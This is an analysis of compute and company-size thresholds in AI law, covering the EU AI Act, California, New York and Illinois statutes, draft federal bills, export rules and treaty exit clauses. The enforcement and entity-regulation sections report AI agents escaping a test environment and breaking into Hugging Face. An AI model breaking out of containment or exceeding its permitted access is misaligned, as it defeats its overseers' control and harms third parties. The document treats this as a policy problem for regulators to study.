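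The permitted amount also grows with the original model's training compute. Someone modifying a model with Grok-3's training compute (4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP) could use about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without crossing the threshold, fifteen times the compute that puts a new model in the upper tier. A fixed threshold would avoid this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes one in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. Under the bill, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have created a new covered model.

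The Commission could still find that a smaller modification had changed a model significantly. Its reasoning also implies that the original provider of a model with systemic risk should account for ordinary fine-tuning in its risk assessment. If the original model is in the lower tier, nobody has to make such an assessment, and a dangerous modification could go unexamined until the Commission designated the modified model as having systemic risk.

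### Small firms, open models and the Omnibus

Unlike some American state laws, the Act has no revenue test for model providers. Small firms are protected mainly by the compute thresholds, since few can afford a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission also promises particular consideration for companies releasing their first model with systemic risk.

The maximum fine can take a larger share of a small firm's turnover than of a large one's. It is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies to firms with turnover below €500 million. A provider with €20 million in turnover could in principle be fined three-quarters of its turnover, while OpenAI's maximum on its 2025 revenue would be about $390 million, or 3%. The Commission can set a lower fine according to the circumstances.

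Providers of open-source models do not have to produce the technical documentation or the information for businesses that build on the model, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. To qualify for these exemptions, they must publish the parameters and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free, although the Commission disregards payments between microenterprises. A model does not qualify if its licence bars commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. The exemptions do not apply to models that pose systemic risk, so a developer cannot avoid the upper tier's obligations by making its model open source.

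In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the AI Omnibus. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), this package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The package also bans systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written before the EU adopted the package, noted that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The high-risk rules cover particular uses of AI, such as hiring. Delaying them while keeping the model tiers on schedule moved the EU somewhat closer to regulating the largest models and leaving most use alone, at least until the end of 2027.

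### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered security, external testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, and also covered copyright.

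In July, AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic reported similar events. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report in October that the AI Office was investigating both companies, and noted that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered such incidents.

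The dispute is about when a model becomes subject to the Act. Some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official told the press that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. If a court rejects the Commission's reading, the Act might not cover harm from a frontier model that its developer has never sold.

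Internal deployment raises a similar problem. The Commission treats a model as on the market if the developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to providing a product to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. It is less clear whether that covers a model that the company uses only for internal AI research.

On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had therefore received some information about the danger through the reporting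 duty, but not enough to judge its scale. Virkkunen said that requests for information were the first step and that formal investigations could follow, which suggests that the "investigation" in the October reports was still at the questioning stage.

### Whether 10²⁵ catches too many models

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. They think such a threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10²⁵ also covers models from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. They would review the threshold twice a year, since better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while society's growing ability to cope with a given risk and the regulator's limited staff are reasons to raise it.

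The usual argument that catching too many models does little harm, because the duties are light, holds better for large developers than for small ones. Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for the cost of compliance, but suppose it takes a team costing $3 million a year. That is about 0.01% of what OpenAI spent in 2025, but 13% of the cost of a single 10²⁵ run. Large developers can also reuse some safeguards across their models, so an extra model above the line costs them little. The burden is heaviest for a company whose only large model has just crossed the line, though that company also has the best chance of rebutting the presumption.

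The AI Office has more reason to complain. A report by the research group Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the office spreads its evaluators over dozens of middling models, it will have less time for the few that might be dangerous.

But raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would be a crude way to save that time. In mid-2025, none of the OpenAI or Google models whose training compute Epoch AI had estimated would have been in the upper tier. On Epoch's median projection, the number of models above the new threshold would then match the study's target for perhaps a year before exceeding it.

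The AI Office could instead keep 10²⁵ as the notification threshold, readily accept rebuttals for models well behind the frontier, and concentrate its own testing on the strongest ones. Companies would then spend little more on compliance than they do now, and the office would still be notified of a model that turned out to be more capable than its training compute suggested.

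## California, New York and Illinois: exempting small developers

The EU AI Act relies on compute thresholds to spare small firms, but American legislators have added a financial test. Under most of their bills, a developer bears the main duties only if it has trained a very large model and is itself large. Legislators have rewritten the financial test repeatedly since 2024, switching between what a developer spends and what it earns. The choice determines whether a well-funded laboratory with no products counts as small.

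### From training costs to revenue

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Critics expected falling compute prices to push many ordinary models over that threshold, so the legislature added a second condition, that the computing for the training run cost at least $100 million, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recount in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Developers of covered models would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. For fine-tuning, the bill set separate thresholds of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and more than $10 million in cost.

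At the compute prices used earlier, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $225 million, so the cost condition would have exempted almost nobody at first. If prices fell by 30% a year, the condition would start to exempt models after a little over two years. A developer could then train a model in 2029 without any duties, even if an equally capable model had been subject to duties in 2026.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting.

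A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which exempts more developers than the bill he had vetoed. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. The heavier duties apply only to developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. Smaller developers above the threshold only have to report serious incidents and publish a report when they release a new model. SB 53 does not address dangerous models below the threshold, which Newsom had warned about in his veto message, but it requires a state department to review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes.

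New York's RAISE Act changed from a spending test to a revenue test. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models, and it also covered some distilled models. It barred these developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to SB 53. The amended version uses the $500 million revenue threshold and drops the ban on releasing such models.

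Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which adds independent audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a developer follows its published framework, which readers cannot do themselves.

| Text | Training covered | Size test for the main duties | Main duties | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | 10²⁶ FLOP | $100 million cost of the run | safety plan, shutdown ability, reasonable care | vetoed September 2024 |
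| SB 53, California | 10²⁶ FLOP, with later modification | $500 million annual revenue | published framework, reports on internal use | in force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act as passed, New York | 10²⁶ FLOP | $100 million spent on training compute | safety protocol, no release at unreasonable risk | passed June 2025 |
| RAISE Act as amended, New York | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million annual revenue | published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | in force from January 2027 |
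| SB 315, Illinois | frontier models | large developers | transparency duties, independent audits | audits from 2028 |

Exempting small firms has not won over every opponent. Utah's HB 286 had the same 10²⁶ and $500 million thresholds and would have required a public safety plan and incident reports from large developers. The White House told the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

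### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should drop compute as its main trigger. They would instead have it cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. They call this entity-based regulation. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

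Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released shortly before Newsom's veto. The next advance had been expected to come from a much larger training run, but OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning to make the model reason before it answered. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Such models also benefit from inference-time scaling. A developer can run hundreds of small models together, or connect them to other software through scaffolding, and build a system far more capable than any of its parts.

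With a compute threshold, lawmakers must also settle awkward questions of definition. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what to do about a model that keeps learning after release. They also imagine a covered model discovering a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a powerful successor below the threshold. Under a test based on the firm, neither case would affect who is covered. The developer could report regularly on any major new ability in the models it is training, storing or running.

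Ball and Ramakrishnan draw on financial regulation because they think a frontier developer is more like a bank than a drugmaker. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug changes little once it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Similarly, a spy might steal a developer's algorithms, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems, and a rule about the properties of models would address neither risk.

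The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 supports the case for placing duties on companies to cover internal deployment. A duty on OpenAI as a company could have applied whether or not the model had reached the market. Whether the EU's rules apply before that point is disputed. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two congressmen introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, shows how easily a law can miss such a case. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only if they cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The bill might not have applied to the break-in, which began during a test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

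Entity-based regulation works much less well when a small firm has a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread widely, models well behind the frontier could help people build biological weapons. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate such models. They suggest a separate regime for the firms concerned, if there are few enough of them, and heavy spending on society's defences.

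*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that firm size was a useful guide mainly because regulators could identify the companies scaling up pretraining by their use of scarce chips and energy. If more progress comes from cheaper methods, the developer of a dangerous model is less likely to be rich. A test based on firm size therefore works well for inference-time scaling at OpenAI, but badly for a start-up that uses the same technique on an open-weight model.

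It also reaches well beyond training. A large developer's duties would cover how it runs its models, guards its secrets and screens its staff. Few companies would bear the economic burden, and their customers would have no new paperwork, but these companies would no longer be free to deploy as they liked between training runs.

A firm could try to avoid a spending test by dividing its work among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already disregard such arrangements in banking and labour law, and that splitting up would be obvious in an industry with so few firms. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) addresses the same problem by treating legal entities that formally collaborate on a model as one developer.

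### Whether exemptions protect competition

Supporters of size tests say the tests keep the market open. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports that Scott Franklin, a Republican congressman, defends the House's FRONTIER Act by saying it covers a "handful of companies" and spares start-ups. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue similarly and add that a high threshold lets the government's scarce experts focus on the firms that matter most.

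Some evidence from other industries suggests that rules without such exemptions favour large firms. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied websites before and after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. The sites soon used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those suppliers became about 17% more concentrated, apparently because websites dropped the smaller suppliers first.

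A size test can discourage growth. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that unusually many French firms stay just below 50 employees, where many labour rules begin. This is probably a minor problem for frontier AI, because a company with $490 million in revenue is unlikely to turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework.

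Others doubt that exempting small firms protects them. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in 2024 that SB 1047's shutdown requirement would discourage large developers from publishing open-weight models, which would hurt the many academics and start-ups that build on them. A small firm could therefore lose a model it depends on even if the bill placed no duties on it. This argument is much weaker against SB 53, which requires disclosure but does not require developers to be able to shut down copies of their models.

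Incumbents might also gain by shaping the tests that everyone later has to pass. *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, an article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, makes this complaint about a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, under which the leading laboratories would fund the testing body and help build its first tests. The article argues its case without offering evidence, but the incentive it describes is real. Size thresholds reduce this worry, because the tests can't keep out a rival that is exempt from them.

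I expect both effects to be small for the state laws, which mostly require companies to publish documents.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. These laws exempt small developers, so Anthropic is unlikely to have supported them in order to burden small rivals.

### A well-funded laboratory with no revenue

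Suppose a laboratory has raised $5 billion from investors and sells nothing. It spends $1.5 billion in a year, including about $450 million on a single training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and uses the model only for its own AI research. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is a similar company. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product on sale.

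Whether this laboratory counts as large depends on whether the law measures spending or revenue. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer above 10²⁶ FLOP counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates both spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had revenue of more than $50 million. ARI, an advocacy group, proposes a test of 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million of spending in the past year.

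| Text | Size test | Is the laboratory large? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | $100 million cost of the run | yes |
| RAISE Act as passed | $100 million spent on training compute | yes |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act as amended | $500 million annual revenue | no |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 billion spending and $50 million revenue over 36 months | no |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million training cost and $500 million earned from the system | no |
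| ARI | $100 million spending in a year | yes |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | $1 billion R&D spending in a year | yes |

Whether the FRONTIER Act covers the laboratory could depend on whether interest counts as revenue, which the bill's definitions do not settle. If the laboratory kept an average of $2 billion in the bank at 4% interest, it would earn $240 million over three years. The definition of an affiliate requires one company to control another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly.

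Under SB 53, the laboratory would have to report a critical safety incident, but it would not have to publish a framework or tell the state about risks from internal use. If it never released its model, it would not have to publish a report on the model either. Yet the laboratory has no customers who might notice a problem, and it uses the model for AI research that could produce a more dangerous model.

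A revenue test is a reasonable way to spare firms that cannot afford to comply, but spending is a better measure, because a laboratory that can pay $450 million for one training run can afford a safety framework. Congress could delete the FRONTIER Act's revenue condition with almost no effect on small businesses, since very few of them spend $1 billion on AI.

The exemption would do far more damage in a training cap. If a cap applied to OpenAI and Google but exempted firms without revenue, investors could fund a new laboratory that hired the same researchers and carried out the forbidden run.

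### What the federal drafts would allow the government to stop

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, sets three tiers of requirements. Every developer above 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report when it releases a model and report critical incidents. Large developers must also publish a risk framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for an annual audit. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, must hire a licensed organisation to assess their safety continuously. OpenAI would have met both conditions on its 2025 figures alone.

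Regardless of these tiers, the commerce secretary could suspend any frontier developer's development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding.

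The laboratory with no revenue could therefore receive such an order, but the government would be unlikely to learn in time that one was needed. The laboratory would not have to register, be audited or report the risks of using its model internally.

The order does not cover small models, because it applies only above 10²⁶ FLOP. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to consider better algorithms when they review that threshold, but allows them only to raise it. If a new method produced the same dangerous ability with 10²⁵ FLOP, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

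The power is also hard to use against a training run because the risk must be imminent, and developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, sets a similar threshold for harm but makes intervention harder. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, and no other agency could suspend one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Amodei's essay had also listed automated AI research that could speed up those dangers.

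Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved. In June, the federal government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and Amodei had asked for safeguards against political favouritism. But involving a judge takes time, which matters if a model is already spreading. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Some safety advocates were angrier, and Anthropic promised to revise the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

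Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that may not require proof of imminent danger. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to show that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. In September the senators were still debating the courts' role in blocking a model, though Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) had reported that they might introduce the bill that month. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that they had a draft by mid-October, but they had not made public which developers it would cover.

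None of these proposals had become law by 1 December 2026. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and perhaps a House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Trahan began rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte. Her version would add audits of AI systems that help build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

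The original bill would have barred states from imposing their own new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though she has not released the full text. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

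## US federal thresholds and treaty exit terms: limits that expire

A limit that has taken effect can end or loosen in four ways. It can expire on a fixed date, its threshold can rise, it can lift when developers meet a safety milestone, or a government can repeal it or withdraw from it. Developers plan around the expected ending from the start, so exit terms affect how well a limit works while it is in force.

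### The six-month pause of 2023

The best-known proposal with a time limit never took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause was not meant to stop all AI research or the use of systems already on the market. According to Fortune (2023), the signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, though they did not explain how, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies refused.

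Six months was only a minimum. The signatories also wrote that developers should build more powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. This safety milestone could have conflicted with the date. In late September 2023, one company might have resumed training because the six months were over, while another kept waiting because nobody yet had that confidence.

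The conflict never arose because the letter did not lead to a pause. Six months later, Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that a "race to the bottom" had kept executives from stopping.

### Executive Order 14110 and its repeal

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, contained the first compute threshold to take effect, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The order required the Commerce Department to make companies report their planned and ongoing training of powerful models, their measures to protect the models' parameters, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities (Federal Register, 2023). The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

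Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical top speed of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them, so the government would learn about the equipment separately from any report about a training run. Such a cluster could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days at top speed, or in about a month at 40% of that speed.

These numbers applied only until the commerce secretary set technical conditions, which the secretary then had to update regularly. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the order would have let the secretary lower the threshold as algorithms improved.

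President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, which he could do without Congress. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here's what you need to know* reports that officials drafting an export rule in December 2024 believed no closed model had yet passed 10²⁶ operations. The general threshold had therefore probably covered few finished models, if any, before the repeal, although companies planning such models already had to report.

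Repealing a training cap would deprive the government of information and free developers to start runs they had been holding back. The order only required reports, so its repeal had only the first effect. California and New York later wrote the order's 10²⁶ figure into laws with no expiry date.

President Trump signed the next federal order on frontier models, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that agencies are to assess how advanced models might help with cyberattacks and cyber defence. Unlike the previous order, this one relies on classified benchmarking to identify the models it covers. A test of ability does not go out of date when training becomes cheaper, but officials can use it only on a model that already exists, and outsiders cannot check a classified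 threshold.

### A threshold that rose with open models

Five days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Among other things, it required companies to obtain a licence before sending the parameters of the most advanced closed models abroad. It did not limit training or using them in the United States.

The National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) explains how the threshold moved. It started at 10²⁶ operations, including training after pretraining. Published parameters were exempt, as was any closed model trained with less compute than the most advanced published one. In effect, the threshold was 10²⁶ operations or the training compute of the best open-weight model, whichever was higher.

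If xAI had published Grok-3's parameters in mid-2025, for example, the threshold would have risen to 4.6 × 10²⁶. On Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's competitor Anthropic would then have needed no licence to export Claude Opus 4's parameters.

The rule covered models derived from an open-weight model only if the additional training used more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the compute used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. In the Grok-3 example, this threshold would have risen to about 1.15 × 10²⁶ operations. It was the same for everyone, whereas the EU's one-third threshold depends on which model a company modifies.

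The rule's drafters had a sensible reason for the moving threshold, since guarding a model's parameters achieves little if a foreign military can download a stronger model for free. But the threshold rose because control had become futile, even if the danger had grown. According to Transformer, officials wrote in the leaked December draft that models trained with 10²⁶ operations would significantly lower the barriers to activities that threaten national security. Publishing one such model would have spread that danger and also loosened the rule.

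The same mechanism would be more harmful in a training cap. A developer outside the treaty could publish a very large model, which would allow everyone bound by the treaty to train one just as large. The model would not need to perform well, because the threshold would depend on compute, not ability.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to begin complying with the export rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. A year later, the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to repeal it, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO also concluded that Commerce's announcement that it would not enforce the rule was a rule that Commerce had to submit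 to Congress.

The formal repeal came eighteen months after the announcement. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that a November 2026 rule rescinded the old one, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 November as the date it took effect. Careful exit terms would not have helped, because a government that stops enforcing a limit does not need to use them.

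### How quickly a fixed cap weakens

A cap can also stop protecting against dangerous models while its text stays the same. Suppose a model would need 10²⁷ FLOP today to acquire some dangerous ability, and a treaty caps training at 10²⁶, leaving a tenfold margin. If better algorithms divide the compute needed by *r* every year, the margin lasts log 10 / log *r* years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Tenfold margin lasts | Improvement within the cap over five years |
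|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.5 years | about 100 times |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | about 240 times |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | about 7,800 times |
| 60 times | 7 months | about 780 million times |

*The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites the research behind the first row, which estimates that better algorithms for language models and image classifiers contribute as much as doubling training compute every nine months. The other rates are assumptions that show how sensitive the result is. Three times a year is close to the cited estimate. Sixty times a year could perhaps describe a few months after a breakthrough, but the last column shows that it would be absurd as a lasting trend.

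The margin lasts 1.7 years if the doubling takes six months and 3.3 years if it takes twelve, so even small errors in the estimate matter. The estimate also describes average progress, while a treaty would address particular abilities, such as designing a pathogen, and the compute needed for them may fall much faster or slower. An average over several years would also hide a sudden jump such as DeepSeek-R1's gain in reasoning.

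A cap might itself change the rate of progress. It would probably slow progress by preventing researchers from trying new methods in the largest runs, but it would also give every developer a stronger reason to get more out of a legal run. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

A fixed compute cap could continue to affect few companies, but its protection would weaken as algorithms improve. The treaty's parties could preserve the margin by lowering the cap. At the cited rate, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²⁴ within five years. It would then forbid runs costing little more than $2 million and affect many more companies. The parties could instead slow algorithmic progress, which is why MIRI's draft treaty restricts efficiency research.

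### How earlier treaties end

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026), a researcher at ETH Zürich, asks when a cap on training compute should loosen. Finke compares nine agreements on weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, then sets four criteria for a good exit condition and grades seven designs against them. The grades are Finke's qualitative judgements, and no experiment or survey supports them.

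None of the nine agreements specifies what would have to be achieved before it ends entirely. They mostly deal with a country that wants to leave early. The terms and outcomes vary a lot:

| Agreement | Duration | Terms for leaving | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| START, on nuclear arms | 15 years, with a 5-year extension | extraordinary events, 6 months' notice | the Soviet Union collapsed before the term ended |
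| Washington Naval Treaty | minimum term | any reason, 2 years' notice | several violations, then notice from Japan |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | unlimited | extraordinary events | US withdrawal in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | unlimited | extraordinary events, 3 months' notice | no withdrawals, but Russia admitted a violation |
| Paris Agreement | no end date | after 3 years, 1 year's notice | the US left, rejoined and gave notice again |
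| Vienna Convention, on ozone | no end date | after 4 years, 1 year's notice | no withdrawals |

The Washington treaty is an especially useful comparison because, like a training cap, it set numerical limits on things nobody had built yet. New START, a successor to START, shows that even an extension may not keep an agreement working. A month before it was due to expire, its parties extended it for five years, but Russia suspended its participation before the extension ran out.

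Countries can also dispute whether a withdrawal for "extraordinary events" is valid. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003, and many other members still do not accept that its withdrawal was valid. Even if an agreement has no exit clause, international law lets all the parties end it together, and sometimes lets one leave after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks that a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI might count as such a change.

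### Exit designs for an AI treaty

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to a training cap, that some countries outside the agreement could still develop frontier AI, and that no party can remotely shut down another's chips. In this scenario, a good exit condition should above all be accurate, allowing training to grow only when the risk has fallen. In descending order of importance, it should also leave countries some control over their own policy, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties.

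| Exit design | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | medium | low | high | medium |
| Fixed time limit | low | medium | high | high |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | low | high | low | medium |
| No AI-related incidents | medium | medium | high | low |
| A global AI development project | medium | low | high | low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | high | medium | medium | low |
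| Conditions written later | not graded | high | not graded | medium |

Progress in safety scores highest on accuracy, but it needs a testable milestone. Finke quotes one from MIRI's draft treaty, an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining also depends on a milestone. An expert council could decide whether scientists had reached such a consensus, but governments may not want to leave that decision to a council that weighs unemployment, misuse and loss of control differently than they do.

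More specific milestones also have problems. A treaty could require mathematical proof that a model cannot produce certain harmful outputs, but many developers consider such proofs unattainable. It could require researchers to explain a model's outputs completely from its internal workings, but they have not agreed on what a complete explanation would be.

A third possibility is to require that a model resist attempts to misuse it. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. The developer then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first test would have released developers too early.

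Companies with billions of dollars at stake would try to satisfy any milestone, whether or not it made their models safer. Opponents of release could also cheat, for example by deliberately causing an incident if release required a period without AI-related incidents. Existing systems would remain in use under a training cap, but their safety record would provide only weak evidence about much stronger models.

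Finke recommends a combination in which the cap would last five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. The proposal is modelled on the Vienna Convention, whose members committed mainly to research and agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. An AI treaty would instead impose the limits immediately and leave only the exit conditions for later.

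This plan favors whoever wants the cap to end. The cap expires after five years unless the parties agree otherwise, so a country can end it by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing the extension. The design could therefore become a fixed time limit, which Finke grades low on accuracy, the most important criterion. One of his variations would let a smaller group of countries approve the next phase, which would at least prevent a single country from blocking agreement.

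A country could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the treaty obtained enough chips and started building, a member could leave in time to keep its lead. But a member that already runs large data centres for inference could begin a forbidden run as soon as the notice period ended, so the other members would get only four months' warning. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could develop frontier AI.

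### Whether an expiry date helps

A sunset makes it easier to agree to a limit whose benefits are uncertain. If the danger turns out to be smaller than expected, the limit ends without a repeal vote. Governments also give up less control over their own policy. Finke expects governments' views of AI to change quickly and argues that a country without a legal way out is more likely to break the agreement. A known end date forces the parties to review the evidence.

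But a developer facing a fixed date can wait for it to pass and gains nothing from solving a safety problem early, whereas a milestone would reward it for doing so. Finke points out that developers who expect the agreement to end can use the time to prepare for faster development, and that they and others can focus their lobbying on the renewal decision. The parties might have to restrict those preparations too, which would make the treaty harder to enforce and have it regulate more of ordinary business.

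Leaving inference free makes it easier for a company to prepare for the day the cap expires. Until then, it can use its chips to serve paying customers rather than leave them idle, and it can move them to training that day. These preparations would be legal and would look like normal growth.

If the compute available for the largest run kept growing at Epoch AI's rate of 4.6 times a year, it would roughly double during a six-month pause and grow about 2,000-fold during a five-year cap. The five-year figure is probably too high, because companies that could not train better models would have less reason to buy chips. But even if available compute only doubled each year, it would grow 32-fold over five years. Developers would also have five years of better algorithms to use in their first large run after the cap ended.

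Without a cap, developers would have trained and tested many models of intermediate size. If a cap suddenly expires, they could skip these and learn what the largest model can do only after training it. An expiry date is therefore much safer for a six-month pause or a reporting duty than for a cap that has held for years.

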